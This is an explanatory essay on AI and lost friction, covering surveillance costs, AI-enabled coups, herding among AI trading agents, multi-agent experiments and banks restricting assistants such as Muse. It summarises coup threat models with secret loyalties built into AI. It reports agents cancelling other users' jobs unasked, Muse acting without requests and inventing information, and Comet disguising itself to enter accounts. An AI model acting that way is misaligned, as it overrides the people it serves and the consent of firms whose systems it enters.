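Limited effort also protected citizens from the state. The Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a suspect whose car police had tracked by satellite for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation.

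In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that secretly following a suspect with a team in cars cost $275 an hour, while a satellite tracker used for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. Over 28 days, that is about $185,000 compared with $240. They proposed a rough rule for judges that a new technique probably violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one.

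Their figures cover following people but not understanding what they say, which stayed expensive for a long time. If a citizen writes and says 10,000 words in a day, someone reading 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes to read them. Reading a million citizens' words would take about 83,000 people working eight-hour shifts. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of about 16 million. If software could read one person's daily words for a fifth of a cent, covering a million people would cost $2,000 a day.

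As the Stasi also shows, the effort surveillance required protected people whom the state had no particular reason to watch, but it did little for a known dissident, whom the state considered worth a team of officers. Courts can replace a practical limit with a legal one, though this helps only where governments obey judges. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations, however easy the records are to get.

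### Orders that people had to carry out

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers who had got into the chamber voted unanimously to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the reluctance of soldiers and police. Their delay left time to correct an error, just as slow depositors give a bank time. Machines that sealed the building in ten minutes would probably have prevented the vote.

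Officials can also refuse, although somebody else may then do the job. When Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the Watergate special prosecutor in 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both resigned, and the next in line carried out the order. But the public saw from the resignations that something was badly wrong, and within two weeks there was a new special prosecutor.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. AI that surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do much of this work, so a small group that controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate.

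They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one leader and follow orders whether or not they are lawful. Somebody inside an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems that appeared to serve the army or the government would act for the plotter at the decisive moment. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup that nobody else was equipped to resist. They consider leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and they include established democracies among the countries at risk.

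Needing fewer people also makes a plot easier to keep secret. If each participant has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plot that needs n people stays secret with probability

0.99ⁿ

The chance is below 1% with 500 participants and 82% with 20. Real participants influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but the number of participants has a large effect.

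The argument is weaker where the work is physical. A plotter with excellent software but no robots still needs people to occupy buildings and arrest opponents, and those people can refuse. The argument is stronger for armed forces that rely on drones, or for a president who already controls the army and mainly needs a compliant civil service.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose much of their influence even if nobody tried to seize power. Governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. Each time an organisation replaces people with AI to save money or keep up with a rival, it needs them a little less. Laws and elections would remain for a time, but leaders would be under less pressure to respect them. A company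 that had grown rich from AI could then lobby for rules that suited it, so people who had lost economic influence would lose political influence too.

Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike threatens most of its income, so it has to negotiate. If AI companies later provide nearly all the revenue and wages only 5%, the government can ignore the strikers for years. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over a much longer period and found that greater reliance on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

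AI could also give citizens new influence. The software that fills a tribunal's inbox can help a tenant challenge a landlord or a journalist check thousands of public records. The result depends partly on whether governments answer citizens' requests or make them harder to send.

### When people obeyed anyway

A more basic objection is that dependence on people has often protected nobody. Slaveholders relied almost entirely on the labour of people they gave no rights. In July 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland told his men they were to shoot the Jewish inhabitants of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men took the offer at first, though others dropped out once the shooting began. The battalion killed about 1,500 people. In Stanley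 Milgram's best-known experiment on obedience, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest setting of what they believed was an electric shock machine.

Soldiers who are free to disobey can also use that freedom to overthrow a government. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them succeeded. An army of machines that reliably refused to take part in a coup would have prevented many of these.

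Given this history, human reluctance is hard to defend as a dependable safeguard, and Davidson and colleagues do not propose relying on it. They want AI developers and governments to build systems that refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable AI so that no group has it alone. A system that refused to help with coups could be a better check than most police battalions have been. But whoever controls its training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, whereas Yoon would have had to persuade his soldiers one by one.

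## When many agents respond at once and alike

Suppose a share price drops by 2% and 1,000 AI agents react within a second. If 500 of them have instructions to buy bargains and 500 to sell to limit losses, the buyers take what the sellers offer and the price barely moves. If 950 have instructions to sell, there are few buyers, and the price keeps falling until slower traders step in to buy. The agents react equally fast in both cases, but their combined effect on the price is larger in the second because more of them have the same instructions.

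### How a little agreement adds up

Suppose each of N bank customers has a probability p of withdrawing on a given day. On average Np of them withdraw, however alike they are. But the variance of the number who withdraw is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two customers' decisions. It is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from the average.

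If a bank has a million customers and each has a 1% chance of withdrawing money on a given day, 10,000 withdraw on an average day. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is about 100, so the bank can expect between 9,700 and 10,300 withdrawals almost every day. If the correlation between any two customers' decisions is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950, nearly as large as the average itself. Nobody comparing two customers' records would notice such a weak correlation, but it adds up across about 500 billion pairs of customers.

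The formula does not determine how many customers leave on a bad day. In one pattern that produces a correlation of exactly 0.01, each customer has a 0.9% chance of withdrawing on each of 99 days out of 100 and a 10.9% chance on the other day. On that day about 109,000 customers leave, and a bank that can survive at most a 10% loss fails. Having more customers would not help, because a larger group averages out independent choices but not shared swings.

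The only link between the customers in this example is a shared probability of withdrawing, which changes from day to day. They never communicate or watch one another. If V is the variance of that probability, the correlation is V/[p(1 − p)]. Anything that makes all the agents more likely to withdraw on the same day is enough to correlate their withdrawals.

Agreement can also be useful. If one energy tariff is cheaper for everybody, there is no reason for agents to disagree about it.

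### Where the sameness comes from

The most obvious source of correlation is that a few companies supply the models behind most agents. Suppose the decisions of customers who use the same model have a correlation of 0.01, and those of customers who use different models have none. With a million customers on one model, the standard deviation of the number who act is 9,950. Splitting the customers equally among four models halves it, and splitting them among a hundred reduces it to 1,000.

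Even that may be too hopeful, because different models can behave similarly. If customers on different models have a correlation of 0.005, the standard deviation with four models is about 7,900, and adding more models cannot bring it below about 7,000. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who warned about agents and bank runs, also raised this problem in November 2026. According to EconoTimes, he said that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could respond similarly to news, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely.

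Agents on different models may still act alike because they read the same data. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. If thousands of agents copy the same rating, they all repeat any mistake the analyst made. The survey also cites a simulated stock market in which similar prompts produced correlated trading. Most owners will probably never change the instructions their agent comes with, so human inertia could make agents more alike. Agents can also copy one another, which can set off a threshold cascade, in which each agent acts once enough others have.

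Financial authorities have worried about this for some time. In February 2025, Barr said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). That October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the financial system for the G20, warned that reliance on the same models and specialised hardware could lead to herd-like behaviour, as Sharecafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks* reported. The FSB has since set out 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI.

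The Bank of England has focused more on agents. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden has warned that trading agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and may require new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee extended the concern to payments and investment services (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Committee member Jonathan Hall also warned that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

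These are all warnings about what might happen. Barr himself said in November that traders were not yet widely using generative AI for autonomous trading.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders overwhelmed a market long before they used language models. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the official report by two US regulators. Worries about European debt had already unsettled investors on the day of the crash. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

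At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using software set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar or larger size, the group had combined manual trading with software that factored in price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

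Volume was a poor guide to how many real buyers there were. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. But they rarely hold more than a few thousand, so they soon sold them, increasingly to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A program set to sell 9% of volume sells 900 contracts a minute when volume is 10,000 and 5,400 when it is 60,000, even if most of the extra volume comes from traders reselling the same contracts to one another.

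The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Investors who wanted to hold the contracts bought about ten times as many as usual, but 30,000 fewer than other investors sold. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price then steadied.

By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent, but the same fall in prices triggered many of them at once, and a significant number of firms withdrew completely. With so few offers to buy or sell left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices had recovered by about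 3 p.m., after people had checked their data and returned to the market.

These firms had each built their own version of the pause from different combinations of signals, yet many still left together. Different software therefore doesn't guarantee different behaviour in a crisis. Behaviour can also become dangerous without changing. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the E-Mini's trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day just as they had on the previous three days.

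### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model choose repeatedly between two identical roads. If a share s of the drivers takes one road, the average journey in minutes is

60 + 160(s − ½)²

An even split gives 60 minutes. If everyone takes the same road, it is 100.

In one condition, the agents got a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, and journeys averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently to avoid a rush to the other road that didn't happen. The average journey rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching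 while the others stayed. Hardly any switched, even when the runs continued to 100 rounds.

People did much better in the same game. In 12 groups of 20, paid participants averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw the previous day's travel times or the tip with the warning. GPT agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. The human groups may have stayed balanced because their members had different habits, with some usually following the tip and others usually avoiding it. By contrast, among the agents that received the warning, 98 out of 100 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days.

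In mixed groups, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In a group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. If something similar happened in a real market, customers who delegated their choices to agents could do worse than those who chose for themselves.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting the original GPT model reason before it answered cut the average under the warning from about 92 minutes to 70–75. But agents running on the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess one another.

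Giving agents different information shortened their journeys. In groups of 20, journeys averaged 71 minutes when every agent saw the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when every agent got the tip and warning. The average was 65 minutes when 5 agents got the warning and 15 saw the travel times.

### The same number or different numbers

The same team tested the effect of different information more directly in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A, which had just recovered from a failure, could process six jobs, and server B could process two. The agents could not see one another's choices.

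When the agents received a record showing that A was working again, four of the five models sent nearly every job there. A completed six, B stood idle, and three jobs missed the deadline. If each agent had chosen A at random with probability 0.74, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Telling the agents that nine of them were competing did not solve the problem in the two models where the researchers tried it.

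The researchers then put a random number in each prompt, without saying what it was for. Groups of nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine got the same number, and 7.25 when each got a different one. The agents chose A about 74% of the time with shared numbers and 73% with different ones. But with shared numbers, agents in the same group tended to make the same choice, and the published counts imply a correlation of more than 0.8.

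Giving each agent a different number also helped groups using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A, regardless of its number. So a designer cannot assume that a little randomness in the prompt will spread agents out. Claude Haiku did spread its jobs when it had an explicit rule for using the numbers.

Agreement was harmless when there was enough capacity. With six jobs left instead of nine, all the agents could choose A and lose nothing.

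### Agents that ignore the crowd

The best evidence against the herding worry comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), in which two Federal Reserve economists repeated an experiment originally run on 32 finance professionals. Each trader gets a private signal about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, and can see how others have traded. Herding here means ignoring the private signal to follow the market.

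The language models herded less than the professionals. They followed their own signal in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for people. Earlier trades led them to disregard their own signal in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and in those cases the models traded against the trend. They may even have been too independent, since other people's trades can contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee told them how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more often when doing so was profitable, but were still reluctant.

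*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found something similar for price bubbles. In a type of experimental market where people usually produce a boom and a crash, most language models kept prices near the asset's true value. GPT-3.5 inflated prices without a clear crash, and Mistral and Grok 2 produced modest run-ups. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimism spread and produced self-fulfilling bubbles.

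Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with those from the roads and servers because the traders in their study had separate private signals. Suppose 1,000 agents each follow their own information and ignore the crowd. Their errors will partly cancel out if each has researched a company independently, but if all have read the same false headline, they will all sell, even though none is herding in Hansen and Lee's sense. The FSB is worried about the effect of many traders relying on the same model, which Hansen and Lee deliberately left out.

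### A separate agent for every user

Groups of agents can also fail without making the same choice. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. They ran 77 scenarios, with up to five models, in which users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software.

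In all four settings, teams of agents did worse than a single agent serving everyone, even when team members could message one another. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result with messaging and 7% without it, compared with 64% for the single agent. The gap was smaller in the software queue, where teams achieved 81% and the single agent 92%. With group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

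Some agents did too little. As the number of teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Others acted too soon. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it checked out before the message reached its working context. Some agents also cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking.

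These problems were often fixable. When the software blocked an agent from checking out until it had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Appointing a lead agent helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead agent check out helped little with the group orders.

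In most markets, nobody could appoint a single agent to serve everyone. Such an agent would also be risky because every customer would depend on its judgement. Separate agents for separate users are therefore likely to remain the norm, and the conflicts that Paliskara and colleagues observed are likely to persist.

### How well simulations represent real agents

A laboratory can test the same model that a bank's customers use, which is an advantage over most economic experiments. But models change quickly, and those Hansen and Lee tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. Even one model can behave differently from one day to the next. In the server experiments, the share of Claude Haiku agents choosing A without evidence that it was working ranged from 26% to 45% across tests with identical prompts.

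Simulations may overstate how similarly agents would act, because they give every agent nearly the same prompt. Real agents would know their owners' different balances, debts and plans, and some owners would step in. But most experiments leave out things that could make real agents more alike, such as software updates that reach millions of them overnight.

Evidence from real markets would be more conclusive, but there is hardly any. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that statistical measures of herding exist. None of the studies it reviewed had applied them to live trading by agents or recorded how agents at different firms affect one another in a live market.

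A bank that knew which customers used agents could use its own records to estimate how correlated their withdrawals are. Suppose 10,000 customers use agents, and each has a 1% chance of withdrawing on a given day. If they decided independently, the daily number of withdrawals would have a standard deviation of about 10. A standard deviation of 100 would imply a correlation of about 0.01 between any two customers' withdrawals, which is enough to cause serious trouble at a bank with a million such customers. But a few quiet months of data could still mislead the bank, because agents may seem independent for 99 days and then all react to the same news.

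## Whether agents really remove friction

An AI agent needs access to its owner's accounts, and the firm that controls this access may lose money by granting it. Most warnings about agents assume instead that an agent can do whatever its owner could do with enough time. In autumn 2026, the largest American banks decided how much access to give agents.

### What Muse could do with a bank account

Meta launched its assistant Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent runs on its own computer in the cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and use its owner's stored passwords without seeing them. It is supposed to ask the owner before sending an email or buying anything.

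With permission, Muse could read a bank account through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 US financial institutions and apps. *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026) lists balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information among the data it could see. According to Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse uses, the agent could also pay with the owner's saved payment method at more than a million businesses, and with a single-use card elsewhere, once the owner had approved the total.

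But The Jerusalem Post reported that Muse still could not transfer money between accounts in October. It could show a saver earning 1% that another bank paid 4%, but the saver had to move the money. Rival assistants had similar limits. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* says the feature cannot move money, pay bills, or open or close accounts, though separate apps connected to ChatGPT may support trades. PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026) describes another assistant with read-only access.

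Software with a browser and a stored password can try to get around these limits by logging in to a bank's website as the customer. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks had detected agents active inside accounts, and that the broker Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

Investors reacted before Muse could move any savings. On 22 September JPMorgan's shares fell by 3.4%, Wells Fargo's by 3.9% and Schwab's by more than 6%. 鲍 reports in *Agent“重塑”服务业！Muse重燃“恐慌”，金融股“躺枪”* that a Goldman Sachs basket of shares exposed to "consumer inertia", including insurers, phone companies and Netflix, lost more than 7% in six trading days. Banks had other bad news that month, as Wells Fargo had just predicted slower growth. The strategist Art Hogan called the fears of disruption far-fetched.

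### Why the banks said no

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents into customers' accounts, because "you don't want rogue agents". A spokesperson told Hong (2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*) that the bank blocks agents that log in with a customer's credentials but supports data sharing through open banking providers, which customers authorize to read their accounts.

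Citigroup and Bank of America had similar policies (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citigroup said it was protecting customers' accounts and information. Bank of America said its limits would stay until it had worked out who is liable when an agent makes a payment. It also wanted a person to approve money leaving an account, and worried about customers who could not trace money an agent had moved.

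Liability is a real problem because lawmakers wrote the rules on unauthorized transfers for people. A US bank must usually refund a transfer that the customer did not authorize. But if a customer gives somebody their password, that person's transfers generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank otherwise. It is unclear how this rule applies to a program that misunderstands an instruction. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) describes such mistakes, reporting that Meta's own employees had complained that Muse took actions they had not requested and gave them made-up information.

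The banks also had a competitive reason. They had told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into better-paying products, and paying 3% on the interest-free deposits of the three largest banks would cost about $47 billion a year. Meanwhile, JPMorgan was building Smart Cash, its own tool for moving spare cash, and Schwab was introducing an assistant called Charley. A bank has little reason to offer a tool that sends customers' money to a rival.

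The October policy served both safety and self-interest, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Better evidence may come from how banks treat agents that can prove whom they act for. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard for such proof, called Poppy. If a bank still kept out agents that met such a standard after the question of liability was settled, safety would be a much less convincing explanation.

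### The right to see data and the right to act on it

American law gives customers some right to share their account data but a much weaker right to have software act for them. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give consumers their data on request, and the Act counts an agent or representative acting for an individual as a consumer. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement this. The rule would have required banks to share, for free, balances, transactions and the details needed to set up payments with any company the customer authorized.

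Banks sued immediately. In 2025 the Bureau decided to rewrite the rule and asked the public who should count as a representative and whether banks could charge for data. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the 2024 rule until the rewrite was finished. By then, Plaid had agreed to pay JPMorgan fees for access to the bank's customer data. Such fees replace the customer's effort with a charge to the company that reads the account, which may well pass it on.

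Even the 2024 rule would not have required a bank to let Muse log in and make a transfer. Britain and the European Union do require banks to accept payment instructions from licensed companies that the customer has authorized, but the customer normally has to confirm each payment, for example with a fingerprint. When Muse reached Britain in November 2026, it had no access to bank information, according to FintecDaily's *Meta(META.US)个人AI助理Muse登陆英国惹恼金融业* (2026). Natalie Lewis, a lawyer at Travers Smith, blamed payment rules that assume a human authorizes every payment.

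Shops can refuse agents too. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Amazon alleged that Perplexity broke federal and Californian laws against computer intrusion because Comet entered customers' accounts disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same rights as the customer it acts for, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

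In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of the site. She reasoned that a customer's permission was not enough if Amazon had refused its own. An appeals court suspended the order later that month. That appeals court had ruled in 2016, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, that a company could not keep entering Facebook accounts, even with their owners' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. If judges apply that reasoning to agents generally, any firm can decide whether its customers' agents may enter the password-protected parts of its site.

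### Cheap transactions and what they cost

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because finding out prices, negotiating and writing contracts make markets costly to use. The title of Shahidi and colleagues' *The Coasean Singularity?* refers to a world in which agents push these costs towards zero, which would make more trades worthwhile. The title is a question because agents also create friction, including congestion and prices that are deliberately hard to read.

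They treat the decision to use an agent as a trade-off between saving effort and getting a good result. Suppose handing over a task saves an hour that the owner values at £20. It is worth doing if

20 > eL

where e is the chance of a mistake and L is what a mistake costs. For a grocery order that could go wrong by £10, almost any agent will do. For a transfer of £10,000 that might vanish, the chance of losing the money has to be below 1 in 500. If the owner spends half an hour checking the agent's work, the saving falls to £10 and the agent has to be twice as reliable. People may therefore delegate their shopping years before their savings, even if the software for both is equally good.

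Shahidi and colleagues also distinguish between agents that customers bring with them and agents that a platform provides. A platform's agent works smoothly because the platform built it, but it can only compare what the platform chooses to show. Smart Cash and Charley are both platform-provided agents.

Congestion appears when making a request takes no effort but answering it uses up time or resources. If 100 diners each want one table and their agents each reserve three, a restaurant district has to set aside 300 tables, of which 200 will be empty. Restaurants could respond by charging a deposit, so diners who used to spend ten minutes on the phone would have to tie up money. The booking service Resy will instead delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

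### Making prices harder to compare

Economists use "obfuscation" to mean anything sellers do to make prices harder to compare. The best-known evidence comes from Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison's "Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet" (2009). They studied small retailers that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a website that listed the cheapest offers first.

For the most basic memory modules, a 1% price increase reduced a retailer's sales by roughly a quarter. Almost no ordinary shop has customers that sensitive to price. The retailers responded by making the listed price a worse guide to the total. Some advertised a module for $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout, which ranked them above an honest rival charging $35 plus $5 for shipping. Pricewatch then required every retailer to offer shipping for no more than $11.

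The retailers responded by advertising a poor-quality module at or near cost and, once customers clicked through, showing them why they should pay more for a better one. Ellison and Ellison found that a low price on the basic module attracted buyers for the better modules, where demand was far less sensitive to price and markups were higher. Very easy search almost eliminated the profit on the product people could compare, but retailers still profited from the ones they couldn't.

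Agents are well equipped to beat some of these tricks. In an experiment on the ticket site StubHub, Thomas Blake and colleagues (2021) found that hiding fees until the checkout increased revenue by about a fifth. An agent could avoid this trick by taking twenty tickets to the checkout and comparing their final prices. It could also read a warranty to the end, which customers rarely do.

Sellers can respond by demanding something that only the customer can supply. Suppose twenty lenders each reveal their real interest rate only after the borrower completes a fifteen-minute video identity check. Comparing all twenty takes the borrower five hours, with or without an agent. Some of these checks prevent fraud, so a regulator could not just forbid them, but it could require lenders to quote a firm rate before the check, much as Pricewatch limited the shipping charge.

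Differences between products are harder to remove through regulation. If every insurer covers slightly different risks, the agent needs information about how much its owner would mind paying a £500 excess on a burst pipe, and the owner may never have thought about it.

### Agents that take the first offer

Agents can also be poor shoppers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers bought meals and home repairs from agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched, sent messages, received offers and paid. The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search tool returned the right businesses.

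The agents did worse when they had to choose for themselves. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. As the number of search results grew from 3 to 100, most models still contacted only a handful of businesses, and the customers' total benefit fell from about 2,000 points to 1,400 with GPT-5 and from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4.

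Suppose a repair can cost anything from £100 to £200, with every price equally likely. An agent with this habit takes the first quote and pays £150 on average. The cheapest of three quotes averages £125, and the cheapest of ten averages £109. If the agent could have collected ten quotes in a minute, taking the first means paying £41 more on average without saving anyone time. Businesses would also learn to compete on speed rather than price.

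*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents shop in a mock online store that placed products in random positions. Every model favoured products in the top row, but different models favoured different columns. The agents were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored and more likely to choose those endorsed by the store. When a seller used another AI to tailor its product description to the agents' preferences, small changes in wording sometimes substantially increased its share of sales.

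The models in both studies are now more than a year old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current agents. Some of the faults also look easy to fix. Paliskara and colleagues found that blocking an agent from checking out until it had read its messages fixed many failed orders, and an instruction to wait for five quotes could work similarly. Sellers' attempts to influence agents will probably last longer, because sellers can study each new model as it comes out.

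### Loyalty to the agent

A customer who uses an agent to find a better bank may never look for a better agent. Muse remembers its owner's goals, habits and friends' dietary restrictions. A rival would have to learn all this from scratch, and the owner would need to reconnect email, payments and accounts. These switching costs grow with use.

Search engines are the closest comparison. Switching takes a few clicks, yet Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on other companies' phones and browsers. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more than 2,000 people to find out why users stay. Hardly any Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing when asked to choose a search engine. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them wanted to keep it afterwards. The researchers also changed some users' default to Bing, and many of them left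 it there. People had stayed with Google partly because they had never tried Bing and partly because they weren't paying attention.

The same inertia would matter more with an agent that manages money. If ten million people each let the same company's agent decide where to keep $4,200, that company would influence $42 billion, as much as Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw on the day before the bank failed. A change in how the agent ranks banks could move a large part of that money without any customer making a new decision.

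Banks would then have good reason to compete for the recommendation of the agent's provider. A bank that now spends $300 on a bonus to attract a customer might instead pay the provider $300 to recommend its account. The customer would be as inert as before, and part of the profit from that inertia would go to the provider. Rules against undisclosed commissions would help, as would a right to take an agent's stored memory to a competing provider.

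Competition between agents could also prevent this. Muse overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the United States within two weeks, which shows that users are willing to try something new. But trying a second free app is easy, and the downloads don't show how many people will move a year of records and permissions out of the first.

### How many people use agents

Many people now use AI, but far fewer trust it to act. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025, up from 44.6% a year earlier. A 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. These figures don't measure the use of agents.

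Downloads are a slightly better measure of use. InternetUA's *Запуск Meta Muse розділив ринок акцій у США* (2026) reports 2.8 million downloads in Muse's first two weeks, or about one for every hundred American adults. Many of those people probably opened it only once, and fewer will have connected a bank account.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study partly by Perplexity staff, examined what people asked the agent in the company's Comet browser to do. Productivity and learning accounted for 57% of requests. The two largest specific uses, help with courses and shopping for goods, together made up only 22%. The users were early adopters, who are probably more willing than most people to delegate.

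PYMNTS reported that a much higher share, 37%, of "AI power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing money. This is weak evidence about everyone else, since heavy users of AI are the people most likely to use it for any given task. The survey also found that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase. The Mills review found much less enthusiasm among British adults in general.

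### Which frictions fall first

An agent can compare public prices without anyone's permission, so the effort of comparing them is already falling. Filling in forms is the next task to be automated, at least where the agent has all the facts required. Approving transfers takes longer to automate because it depends on the bank, the law and the owner's willingness to let an agent move money.

But an agent that has to ask can still wear down a good deal of inertia, because it keeps asking. Suppose it finds a better savings account and sends its owner a request for approval every month, and the owner has a 10% chance of responding each time. After n requests, the chance that the owner has responded is

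1 − 0.9ⁿ

The formula implies that 72% of accounts would move within a year. Egan and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of depositors shop around in a given year. The formula overstates the share that would move, because someone who ignores the first three requests will probably ignore the rest or turn them off. Even if half of all owners never respond, 36% of accounts would still move in a year.

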